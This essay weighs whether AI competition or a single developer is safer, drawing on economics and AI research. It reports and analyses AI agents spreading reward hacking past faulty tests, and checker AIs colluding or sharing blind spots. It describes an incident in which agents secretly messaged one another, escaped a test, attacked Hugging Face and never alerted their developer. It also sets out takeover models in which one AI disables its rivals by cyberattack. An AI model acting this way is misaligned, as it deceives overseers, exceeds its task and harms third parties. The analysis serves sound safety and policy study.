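Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the idea that a monopoly makes banks careful because they have more to lose. A bank's charter value is the value of its licence, which depends on the profits its owners expect if the bank survives. Suppose a bank can make a loan that has an even chance of earning $30 million or ruining the bank. If the bank fails, its owners lose the charter and $10 million of their own money. If the charter is worth $50 million, the loan has an expected loss of $15 million, so the owners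 refuse it. If competition reduces the charter's value to $5 million, the loan has an expected gain of $7.5 million.

Keeley wanted to explain why American banks began to have serious trouble in the early 1980s, after decades of stability under much the same deposit insurance system. In the working paper's data on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986, banks with more market power held more capital against losses, and their uninsured depositors demanded less compensation for the risk of default.

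*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicolò, 2005) described the evidence as "mixed" and showed that monopoly could also increase risk. A bank with little competition can charge borrowers more interest. Borrowers who pay 12% instead of 6% are more likely to go bankrupt, and they have more reason to choose risky projects that might cover the cost. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) examined about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries, and found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

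Both effects may be real. In a model where borrowers' defaults are only partly correlated, the first few competitors can make banks safer while further ones make them riskier. Later comparisons between countries suggest that the effect of competition also depends on how each country regulates its banks. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* adds a model in which competition makes banks choose safer loans but still leaves them more likely to fail, because lower profits leave them less able to absorb unexpected losses. An AI developer with thin profits might likewise be careful but unable to afford a long delay.

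Charter value probably makes some AI developers cautious. Google held back its chatbot in 2022 partly to protect its search business. But a bank's owners already have its charter, while AI developers are competing for much that none of them has yet won. The more they stand to win, the less likely a developer is to hold back to protect its existing business.

The mechanism that Boyd and de Nicoló describe has a less obvious counterpart in AI. A monopolist that charged high prices might drive customers to open-weight models with fewer safeguards, but this is speculative. Economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks safer or riskier, even with records of thousands of banks and many failures. A few years of experience with about ten AI developers is unlikely to settle the question for AI.

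### Whether competition speeds up innovation

Supporters of a single developer usually assume that it would advance more slowly than competing developers. The best-known study of competition and innovation, by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors in 2005, gives them only partial support. It covered 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It found an inverted U, with innovation highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower at both extremes.

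Whether competition encourages innovation depends on how close the competitors are. Suppose a firm that gets ahead earns 20 and a firm that stays behind earns nothing. If competition is mild, two firms that are level earn 10 each, so either would gain 10 by getting ahead. If competition is fierce, they earn only 2 each and would gain 18, so both have more reason to innovate. But a firm that has fallen behind gains 10 from catching up under mild competition and only 2 under fierce competition, when it may give up. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower.

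Later research did not consistently find this pattern. Juan Correa (2012) re-examined the British data and found that more competition was associated with more innovation before the early 1980s, but found no clear relationship afterwards. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon (2011) studied the computer-chip makers Intel and AMD and estimated that chips would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, but customers would have paid much more.

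The surprising result for Intel makes sense because chips last for years, so even a monopolist has to persuade people to replace the ones they own. AI developers mostly rent out access to their models and can withdraw old ones, so an AI monopolist would face less of this pressure and might slow down more than Intel would have. The three leading AI companies also look more like close rivals than like a leader with discouraged followers. Merging them would therefore probably slow progress, but these studies are weak evidence about how much, because they count patents or measure chips and none covers a product that helps to design its successor.

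### Rival producers and rival inspectors

Competition made the nuclear companies and the garages pay more attention to what earned them money. Reactor owners try to prevent faults because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, whereas garages overlook faults because they keep customers by passing their cars. Competition can therefore improve safety when it is between producers, even where competition between inspectors undermines it.

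Producers also cheat when their customers don't bear the harm. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with devices that detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions until the test was over. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers' real emissions with the competition they faced and found more cheating where competition was stronger. Drivers rarely notice the extra pollution from their own cars, so an honest carmaker had little chance of attracting them with cleaner exhaust.

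AI customers may reward a reliable assistant, but most may have no complaint about the product if it helps a stranger make a biological weapon. Competition is unlikely to prevent this kind of harm unless a regulator makes it expensive for the developer, as the NRC could for a plant's owner by closing a reactor.

The inspectors then need a reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed these incentives. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.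 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Several AI developers could compete under a similar system, as long as they didn't choose their own inspectors. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised don't yet meet that condition, because the companies invite them. With a single public inspectorate, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient inspector, though regulatory capture would still be possible. The inspectorate could also compare different developers' precautions, which would be impossible if there were only one developer.

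Repeating the measurements worked in Gujarat because a second person could take a correct reading from the same chimney. AI inspectors can do something similar for failures that are common enough to learn from, such as agents exceeding their instructions. But if a model behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, a second inspector may repeat the first one's test and get the same wrong result.

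## Whether rival AI systems would check one another

A rival company's AI might make a better second inspector than another copy of the system under test. A different company trained it, and its owner gains by exposing a fault. Brin's reciprocal accountability depends on this, as does much of the broader case for competition. But rivals can keep one another in check only if four things are true:

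1. No system gets so far ahead that the others can't resist it.
2. The systems make different mistakes, so that one notices what another misses.
3. A system that notices misconduct exposes it and doesn't join in or keep quiet.
4. Somebody can then stop the harm before it becomes irreversible.

To check another AI system, a rival must be strong, honest, different from that system and quick to respond. If it lacks any one of these qualities, the check fails. For example, a rival that has the other three is no help if it responds a month late.

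### Whether the leader could overtake everyone else

Most of *The polarity problem*, the draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, is about whether several powerful AIs would remain several. They assume that the first sufficiently powerful AI has a reason to disable the others permanently before they can resist. Whether it succeeds depends on three lengths of time:

- the attack time *A*, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack;
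- the defence time *D*, which a rival needs to prepare a defence;
- the lag *L*, by which the rival's development trails the leader's.

Suppose each AI also needs a time *T* to mature before it can plan an attack or a defence. The leader can attack at time *T* + *A* at the earliest, and the rival can have its defence ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if *A* < *L* + *D*. *T* cancels out, so in this model nobody is safer if AI matures slowly.

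If the rival is 90 days behind and needs 20 days to prepare, the leader wins with any attack that takes less than 110 days. If the rival is only 10 days behind, the attack has to take less than 30 days. The lag puts the rival at a disadvantage even when defending is as quick as attacking, and if the lag is longer than the attack time, the rival loses however quickly it can prepare.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the chance that one AI disables its rival under different assumptions about these times, which they don't claim to know. Someone who is fairly confident that the lag is months and an attack takes days should put the chance at 92% or more. In another example, an attack takes on average twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as a defence, and the chance is about 0.3%.

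A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peaceful coexistence 40 and a failed attack 30. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of victory is above 14%. If the others would punish a failed attack so severely that it was worth nothing, the chance would have to be above 40%. Extra rivals can also deter an attack. A leader with an independent 70% chance of beating each rival has a 49% chance of beating two and a 34% chance of beating three, so under the harsher punishment it would attack two rivals but not three. This assumes that each rival needs a separate attack. If they all run on the same vulnerable software, one attack might disable them all.

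An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack, since a stronger rival may strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want AIs to be uncertain about one another's strength. Public rankings reduce this uncertainty, although they leave out models that companies keep private.

The analysis applies only if someone has already built an AI that seeks power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that more developers make it harder for humanity to decide never to build such an AI, and harder to find and disable one. So they don't conclude that adding developers makes people safer overall, even though they think it makes domination by one AI less likely.

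Millidge expects rival AI systems to keep up with one another. An AI could pull away by improving itself only if it doubled its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a developer with a three-month lead might get one generation ahead at most. Millidge also expects diminishing returns, because each equal improvement in a model's ability to predict text has required roughly doubling the resources. New chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive.

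Even a much more intelligent AI would have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long. Millidge thinks the quickest route would be a cyberattack on the other developers, perhaps one that secretly sabotaged their next models, so success would depend heavily on how well those developers protect their computers. If no attack succeeded quickly, he expects the others would join forces against the leader.

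Some of these reasons are weaker than they were. By METR's figures, a model with a three-month lead could once complete tasks about a third longer than its rival could. The length of tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate the same lead means tasks almost 80% longer. OpenAI also says that it can now improve a model without a major new training run, so training time limits the leader less, though the shortage of chips and electricity still limits everyone.

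### How far behind the followers are

The size of the lag depends on which models are trailing and what the test measures. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is close to Raschka's figure of 93 days for the best open-weight models in December.

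These averages may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not. The lag of half a year or more that Barry found in cyber skills matters most if a cyberattack is the quickest way to disable a rival. Under the formula above, a six-month lag would let the leader win with any attack that took less than six months, however good the rival's defences were.

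The three leading American companies are much closer in capability to one another than to most of the developers behind them. For now, the main check on any of them would therefore have to come from the other two. A merger of all three would remove that check, even if dozens of weaker developers remained.

Followers can shorten the lag by distilling the leader's models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs, partly to make up for American limits on chip sales. According to Reuters, one American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

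Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may keep rivals close in capability without making them a reliable check on one another. Followers can learn only from models they can query, so if the leader keeps its best model for its own research, the gap can widen when it matters most. A follower may also have picked up the leader's mistakes, and so may fail to notice them.

### Shared blind spots

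Suppose three AI systems check another system's work, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three miss that 5% of violations, plus a tiny number by coincidence, so about 5% go undetected. That is 50 times as many as with independent checkers, and only half as many as a single checker would miss.

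Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. In the 71-model set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In the 349-model set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

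Models from the same company were more alike, but models from different companies still shared mistakes. On the smaller collection, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A pair of good models from different companies would therefore typically share more of their mistakes than a pair of mediocre models from one company.

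Some of this overlap in mistakes may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing a mistake, and this will happen more often with good models. But Kim and colleagues also found that 20 models gave similar ratings in a practical task, judging how well job applicants' CVs fitted a vacancy. They simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the agreement was error.

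Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of questions and chance would produce 70%, their similarity is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

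They also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and a weaker relationship remained after adjusting for accuracy. A large Alibaba model judged a small model from the same family to be 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. An AI inspector may therefore be too lenient with a similar system because it makes the same mistakes, even if it has no loyalty to that system.

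Variety among AI models does seem useful where it exists. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more if the two had started with different strengths. This favours having separate developers, provided their methods differ. Distillation, shared training data and staff who move between companies all tend to make their models more alike.

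None of this measures whether models would miss the same dangerous behaviour. The tests were mostly exam questions, and the models are now old. A model may recognise another model's cheating and still ignore it, which is a different failure from getting a chemistry question wrong for lack of knowledge.

### Collusion and imitation

In a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could have very capable AI systems check one another without having to trust any of them. He thought collusion would be fragile because, to keep a secret from people, each system would have to recognise the opportunity, expect the others to keep quiet and do better by keeping quiet itself.

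Developers can make collusion harder by training the systems differently, giving each a narrow task, and limiting its memory and communication. They can also have one system propose a plan and reward others for finding faults in it. If ten critics each have an independent 80% chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all ten do so is about 11%, and a single honest report may be enough to expose the deception.

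Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, had argued earlier that year that sufficiently intelligent AIs could act together as if they were one. An AI with a harmful plan could include in it a share of the proceeds for the AI that had to approve the plan. A clever enough checker would see the offer even if the two had never exchanged a message. Limits on communication would therefore not prevent this kind of collusion, but the checker would have to want something the plan could provide and believe that the other AI would deliver it.

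Drexler's safeguards seem most practical for systems that answer a question and then stop. But companies increasingly use AI agents, which do long tasks with software tools, often in teams where they read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how such agents behave when a teammate cheats, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

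Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that correct code could never pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and allowed the agent to stop and report the fault. In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat in it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that an automated check had accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

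Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents with no accept or reject labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after the planted agent started it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

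Honest agents could slow this, but timing mattered a great deal. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the automated check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These agents were imitating one another rather than agreeing to deceive people, but the difference hardly matters to anyone relying on them to report misconduct. Still, the reviewer's record gives Drexler some support. The reviewer was a copy of the same OpenAI model as the workers, and it caught almost every cheat when that was its job, while other copies joined in the cheating when they had the same task as the cheater. However, the cheats were visible in the code, and a reviewer might do much worse with subtle ones.

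About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the experiments are better evidence about a company that uses copies of its own model to watch one another than about competing companies. The comparison between developers is more encouraging. Every OpenAI model in the experiments became more likely to cheat after seeing that a cheat had been accepted, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

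Which developer's model behaves better seems to depend on the version and the task. Vaid cites other experiments in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so it would be unwise to conclude that Anthropic's models can police OpenAI's. This variation is a modest argument for keeping more than one developer, because nobody could have known beforehand which model to rely on.

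A much larger case of agents helping one another break rules happened outside an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of how well they could attack vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had feared.

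OpenAI gave METR and the safety group Redwood Research about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, had found a way to exchange messages and were helping one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

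Many of the agents recognised that attacking a real company was not part of their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that considered its task impossible, noted "peers doing it" and decided to continue. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, which counts against the idea that self-interest will break up a conspiracy.

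Drexler could fairly answer that OpenAI hadn't met his conditions. Nearly all the activity came from one unreleased model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for about 5%, and the agents had similar tasks and a shared place to leave messages. But OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate, without that shared place, and this is evidently hard to do. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May.

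A rival's AI also could not have raised the alarm in May, because it could not see what was happening inside OpenAI. Competitors can test one another's finished models, but they normally see a rival's private ones only when something escapes. Hugging Face found out because it was attacked, and it reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

### Attack and defence

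Even honest AIs can check a rival only if they act in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that any given AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. On that assumption, they prefer a world with many AIs to a world that one AI dominates, because a tenth of the many AIs would be on humanity's side.

With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is practically certain. Whether ten systems are safer than one depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people from the others. The answer also changes if alignment is likely rather than unlikely:

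| What safety requires | One system, 10% chance of alignment | Ten systems, 10% each | One system, 90% chance of alignment | Ten systems, 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned system is enough | 10% | 65% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| At least half must be aligned | 10% | 0.2% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| All must be aligned | 10% | almost 0 | 90% | 35% |

The first row applies if one aligned AI can hold off nine others, and the last if one misaligned AI can ruin everything. In the rows between, competition helps when developers are good at alignment and hurts when they are bad at it. At a 10% chance of alignment, ten systems are safer than one only if defence has a very strong advantage, so the thought experiment supports competition less strongly than it first appears to.

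If all ten systems depend on the same alignment method, and it works for all of them or for none, as Carlsmith feared, the number of systems makes no difference in any row of the table.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people might keep some influence even if most AIs were misaligned, much as small states gain influence by joining alliances. They also recognise that AIs which never defeated one another might fight for a very long time, with people as civilian casualties. They accept that gambling on one AI could be safer if such conflict were likely enough.

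The balance between attack and defence can also shift as AI improves. Suppose a program has ten security flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
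| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better AI on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. Research that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite points to a similar pattern, in which attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little and may lose it when both invest a lot. If both sides use the same model and it always finds the same flaws, the defender can fix everything the attacker would have found. Shared blind spots make similar systems worse at checking one another's judgement, but these systems may be better at anticipating one another's attacks.

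Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already corrected the flaws, but for a short time an attacker could use the corrections to find them. Faster updates would help, but hospitals and factories can't always restart their computers as soon as a fix appears.

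The attack on Hugging Face is a more hopeful example. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped the company's staff do in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, fast enough to keep up with the attacker. But the first models they tried blocked their requests, because the safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

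Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. A weaker system from another country was more useful to the defenders than a stronger one that refused their requests. A single developer could avoid this problem by giving approved defenders a less restricted model, but Hugging Face would have needed approval before the attack or very soon after it began.

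## Whether a single developer would be easier to control

If one developer built all the most capable AI, no rival company could expose its faults, so a public authority would have to do it. The authority would need to find out what the developer was doing, protect its models from theft and stop the developer if something went badly wrong. Somebody would also have to make sure that neither the developer nor the authority used the AI to seize power.

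Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered most of these problems in Forethought's analysis of a single Western AGI project. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies and to concentrate power, but they aren't sure how large either effect would be. They think a merger could either increase or reduce the risk of theft and the intensity of the race with China.

### Racing at home and with China

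A merger might reduce racing less than one would expect. Teams inside a single project could still compete with each other, and a government could slow several companies down through regulation without merging them. A merger would also remove some useful rivalry, since competing companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

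Pooled computing power would give a merged American project more time for testing only if its lead over China grew. Better security could widen that lead by reducing what China can steal. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or trying to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced.

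Suppose the American lead is six months. If pooling speeds up the American project by four months and China's response speeds up its own by three, the lead grows to seven months. If bureaucracy then delays the Americans by three months, the lead shrinks to four, which is shorter than it was before the merger. Even a longer lead might not produce a longer pause, because a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

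Some readers of the analysis expected centralisation to slow AI much more than the analysis did. One said that many nuclear fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until the field centralised and progress became very slow. Another replied that fusion may have centralised because it was so difficult. The Manhattan Project is often cited as evidence that centralisation need not slow progress, but it was closer to starting a field than to merging an existing one.

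### Guarding one project or several

A thief can attack a project's security systems, its buildings or its staff. If three projects merge into one of the same total size, a thief has fewer security systems to attack but just as many employees to bribe. If the merged project grew much larger than the original three combined, it could have more weak points than they did.

Suppose each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%. Merging the three into a single project with a 10% risk would be much safer, but thieves who had divided their efforts among three targets would now concentrate on one, and its model would be more valuable. The merger would still reduce the chance of a theft as long as the project's risk stayed below 27% under these heavier attacks.

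Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a very serious attack and would have a stronger motive after a merger. A merger could therefore limit how many groups obtained dangerous AI without preserving the American lead.

They also think the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. One critic objected that the companies together would be only as secure as the worst-protected one. This objection matters most if their models are about equally good, as they are at the three leading American companies, because a thief can then steal from the easiest target and still get a model about as good as the others. It matters less if the worst-protected company has a much weaker model.

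### How much weight to give an AI takeover

A single project would have no competitors, so it could keep its best models for itself instead of selling them. Everyone else would then be less capable relative to the project. The project would probably also have closer ties to the White House, since a president can give one project more attention than each of five.

Mainly for these reasons, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad". They stress how uncertain they are, and think how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if, for example, China lacked the chips to speed up or regulation failed to restrain several Western companies.

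They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. Critics think the conclusion depends on this estimate. If an AI takes over, it no longer matters much which people were in charge of it, and people who consider a takeover likely may accept a greater risk of dictatorship to prevent it.

Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then do more good than harm only if the takeover risk started above 15%. At a starting risk of 10%, it would remove two points of takeover risk and add three points of dictatorship risk. At 40%, it would remove eight points and still add three.

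But even if the risk of a takeover is high, the critics' argument holds only if the merger would reduce it. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would do so significantly, because they expect China to race harder in response. If the merger instead raised the risk by a fifth, anyone who feared a takeover would have more reason to oppose it. The dispute is therefore at least as much about how China would react as about how dangerous AI is.

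### Inspecting a company with no equals

If there is only one frontier developer, an inspector can see what it does but may find it hard to judge whether it could do better. Economists have long known of this problem with water and electricity companies. A regulator traditionally sets a monopoly's price to cover its costs. If the company cuts its cost per customer from £100 to £80, the regulator lowers the price to £80 and the company gains nothing from the cut.

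Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that regulators base each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere. If the others spend an average of £85 per customer, a company that spends £100 loses £15 per customer, and one that cuts its costs to £80 gains £5. The company keeps every pound it saves, because its own costs don't affect its price. In Shleifer's model, each company then cuts its costs by the efficient amount, even though the companies don't compete for each other's customers.

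An AI regulator could compare developers on safety instead of costs. If one developer claims it needs a year to start monitoring all its AI agents and another has done it in three months, the regulator has good reason to doubt the claim. If there is only one developer, the regulator can ask outside experts about the claim, but none of them will have run a similar project.

British law treats a regulator's loss of a company to compare with others as a harm in itself. Water companies in England and Wales have regional monopolies, and their regulator, Ofwat, compares them when it sets their revenue and service targets. In January 2024 Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought a smaller company that supplies parts of Surrey, Kent and south London. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found a realistic prospect that the merger would worsen Ofwat's comparisons. According to the CMA's *Completed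 Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024), Ofwat's cost models would probably become less precise, and its benchmarks could lose an unusually good or bad performer. Ofwat reports that in 2015 the CMA judged the harm from Pennon's purchase of Bournemouth Water too small to matter.

Losing a company weakens a regulator's comparisons more when fewer companies remain. If companies' results vary independently, the typical error in an average of sixteen companies grows by about 3% when one disappears. In an average of two, it grows by 41%. A regulator of the three leading American AI developers can compare each with two others. If two of them merged, it could compare each remaining developer with only one other, and after a second merger it would have no other developer for comparison.

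The CMA's proposed partial remedy for the water merger was to keep separate cost and performance information for the company that Pennon had bought. CCW, the water consumers' body, supported this in *Our response to CMA's consultation*. A government could similarly make a single AI developer run two or three separate teams and report on each. But the teams would have the same boss, who would gain nothing from letting one team embarrass another.

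One problem with yardstick competition is that companies can agree to make themselves look equally bad. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) modelled two identical firms that face the same regulator repeatedly, and found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) found that a yardstick can also discourage firms from investing in efficiency. An AI developer might likewise put off an expensive safety improvement if the regulator required only what its rivals already did. And if all three developers are equally careless, the regulator won't notice by comparing them.

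### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
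| Resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 was among the best, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

In one test, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password, but revealed it while explaining that it wouldn't.

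Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. o4-mini did well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests but poorly in Anthropic's misuse tests. The tests measured somewhat different things, but an inspector who had seen only OpenAI's results would have thought better of o4-mini.

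OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It also valued the tests in areas it hadn't made a priority, such as whistleblowing. Outside testers hired by a single developer could provide some of this modest benefit, but they probably wouldn't have built a comparable model.

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from these comparisons. Each company knew its own models better. In the test where Claude did best, testers used attacks they had developed by probing OpenAI's models, which may have made the attacks less effective against Claude. The companies tested only models they had already released, so the exercise couldn't reveal dangers in models they used only in private.

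### Regulators who depend on the company

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation mainly serves private interests. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts this with Shleifer's later theory that regulatory agencies grew in the twentieth century because they were an efficient way to control business. Both theories might well apply to an AI monopoly, which could need a regulator and still capture it.

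A single developer could capture its regulator without bribing anyone. To judge whether a new model is safe, the regulator would need people who understand such models, and most of them would work for the developer. The regulator might hire the developer's former employees, use its tests and ask its engineers what the results meant. The regulator's own staff might hope to work for the developer one day, since no other company would be doing the same work. After a few years, the regulator's sense of what is normal or possible would come largely from the developer.

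Several companies can also capture a regulator. Stigler's examples included trucking, an industry with many firms. But competitors first have to agree on what they want, and any of them may tell the regulator that another's excuse is false. A monopolist faces neither difficulty. A government could reduce its dependence on the developer by paying for independent researchers, giving them chips and access to the models, and making inspectors wait several years before working for it.

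Public ownership wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that they conflicted. A government project racing to build AGI would need a similar split from the start.

### The cost of switching it off

A regulator may hesitate to stop a developer that too many people depend on, even if it has the legal power to do so. The Pentagon learned how hard it can be to leave a supplier after a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out certain uses of Claude connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and in February it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

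By then Claude was deeply embedded in military systems, including Maven, a platform that analyses intelligence. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September. It had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The switch took more than seven months, although the Pentagon badly wanted it and had several rivals to choose from. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, force it to change them or do without its models.

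Dependence on a developer also affects how much danger a regulator will tolerate. Suppose a system might have a flaw that would do $1 trillion of damage, and that switching off the only developer for a month would cost the economy $50 billion. On cost alone, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 5%. Now suppose there are five equal developers, only one of them might have the flaw, and its customers can move four-fifths of their work to the others. Switching that one off for a month would cost $2 billion, so a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%. A regulator that weighed only these costs would therefore tolerate up to 25 times as much risk from a sole developer as from one of five.

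The example assumes that the other four have enough spare chips to take on the work and don't have the same flaw. If they share the flaw, the regulator has to stop all five, and the cost is $50 billion again.

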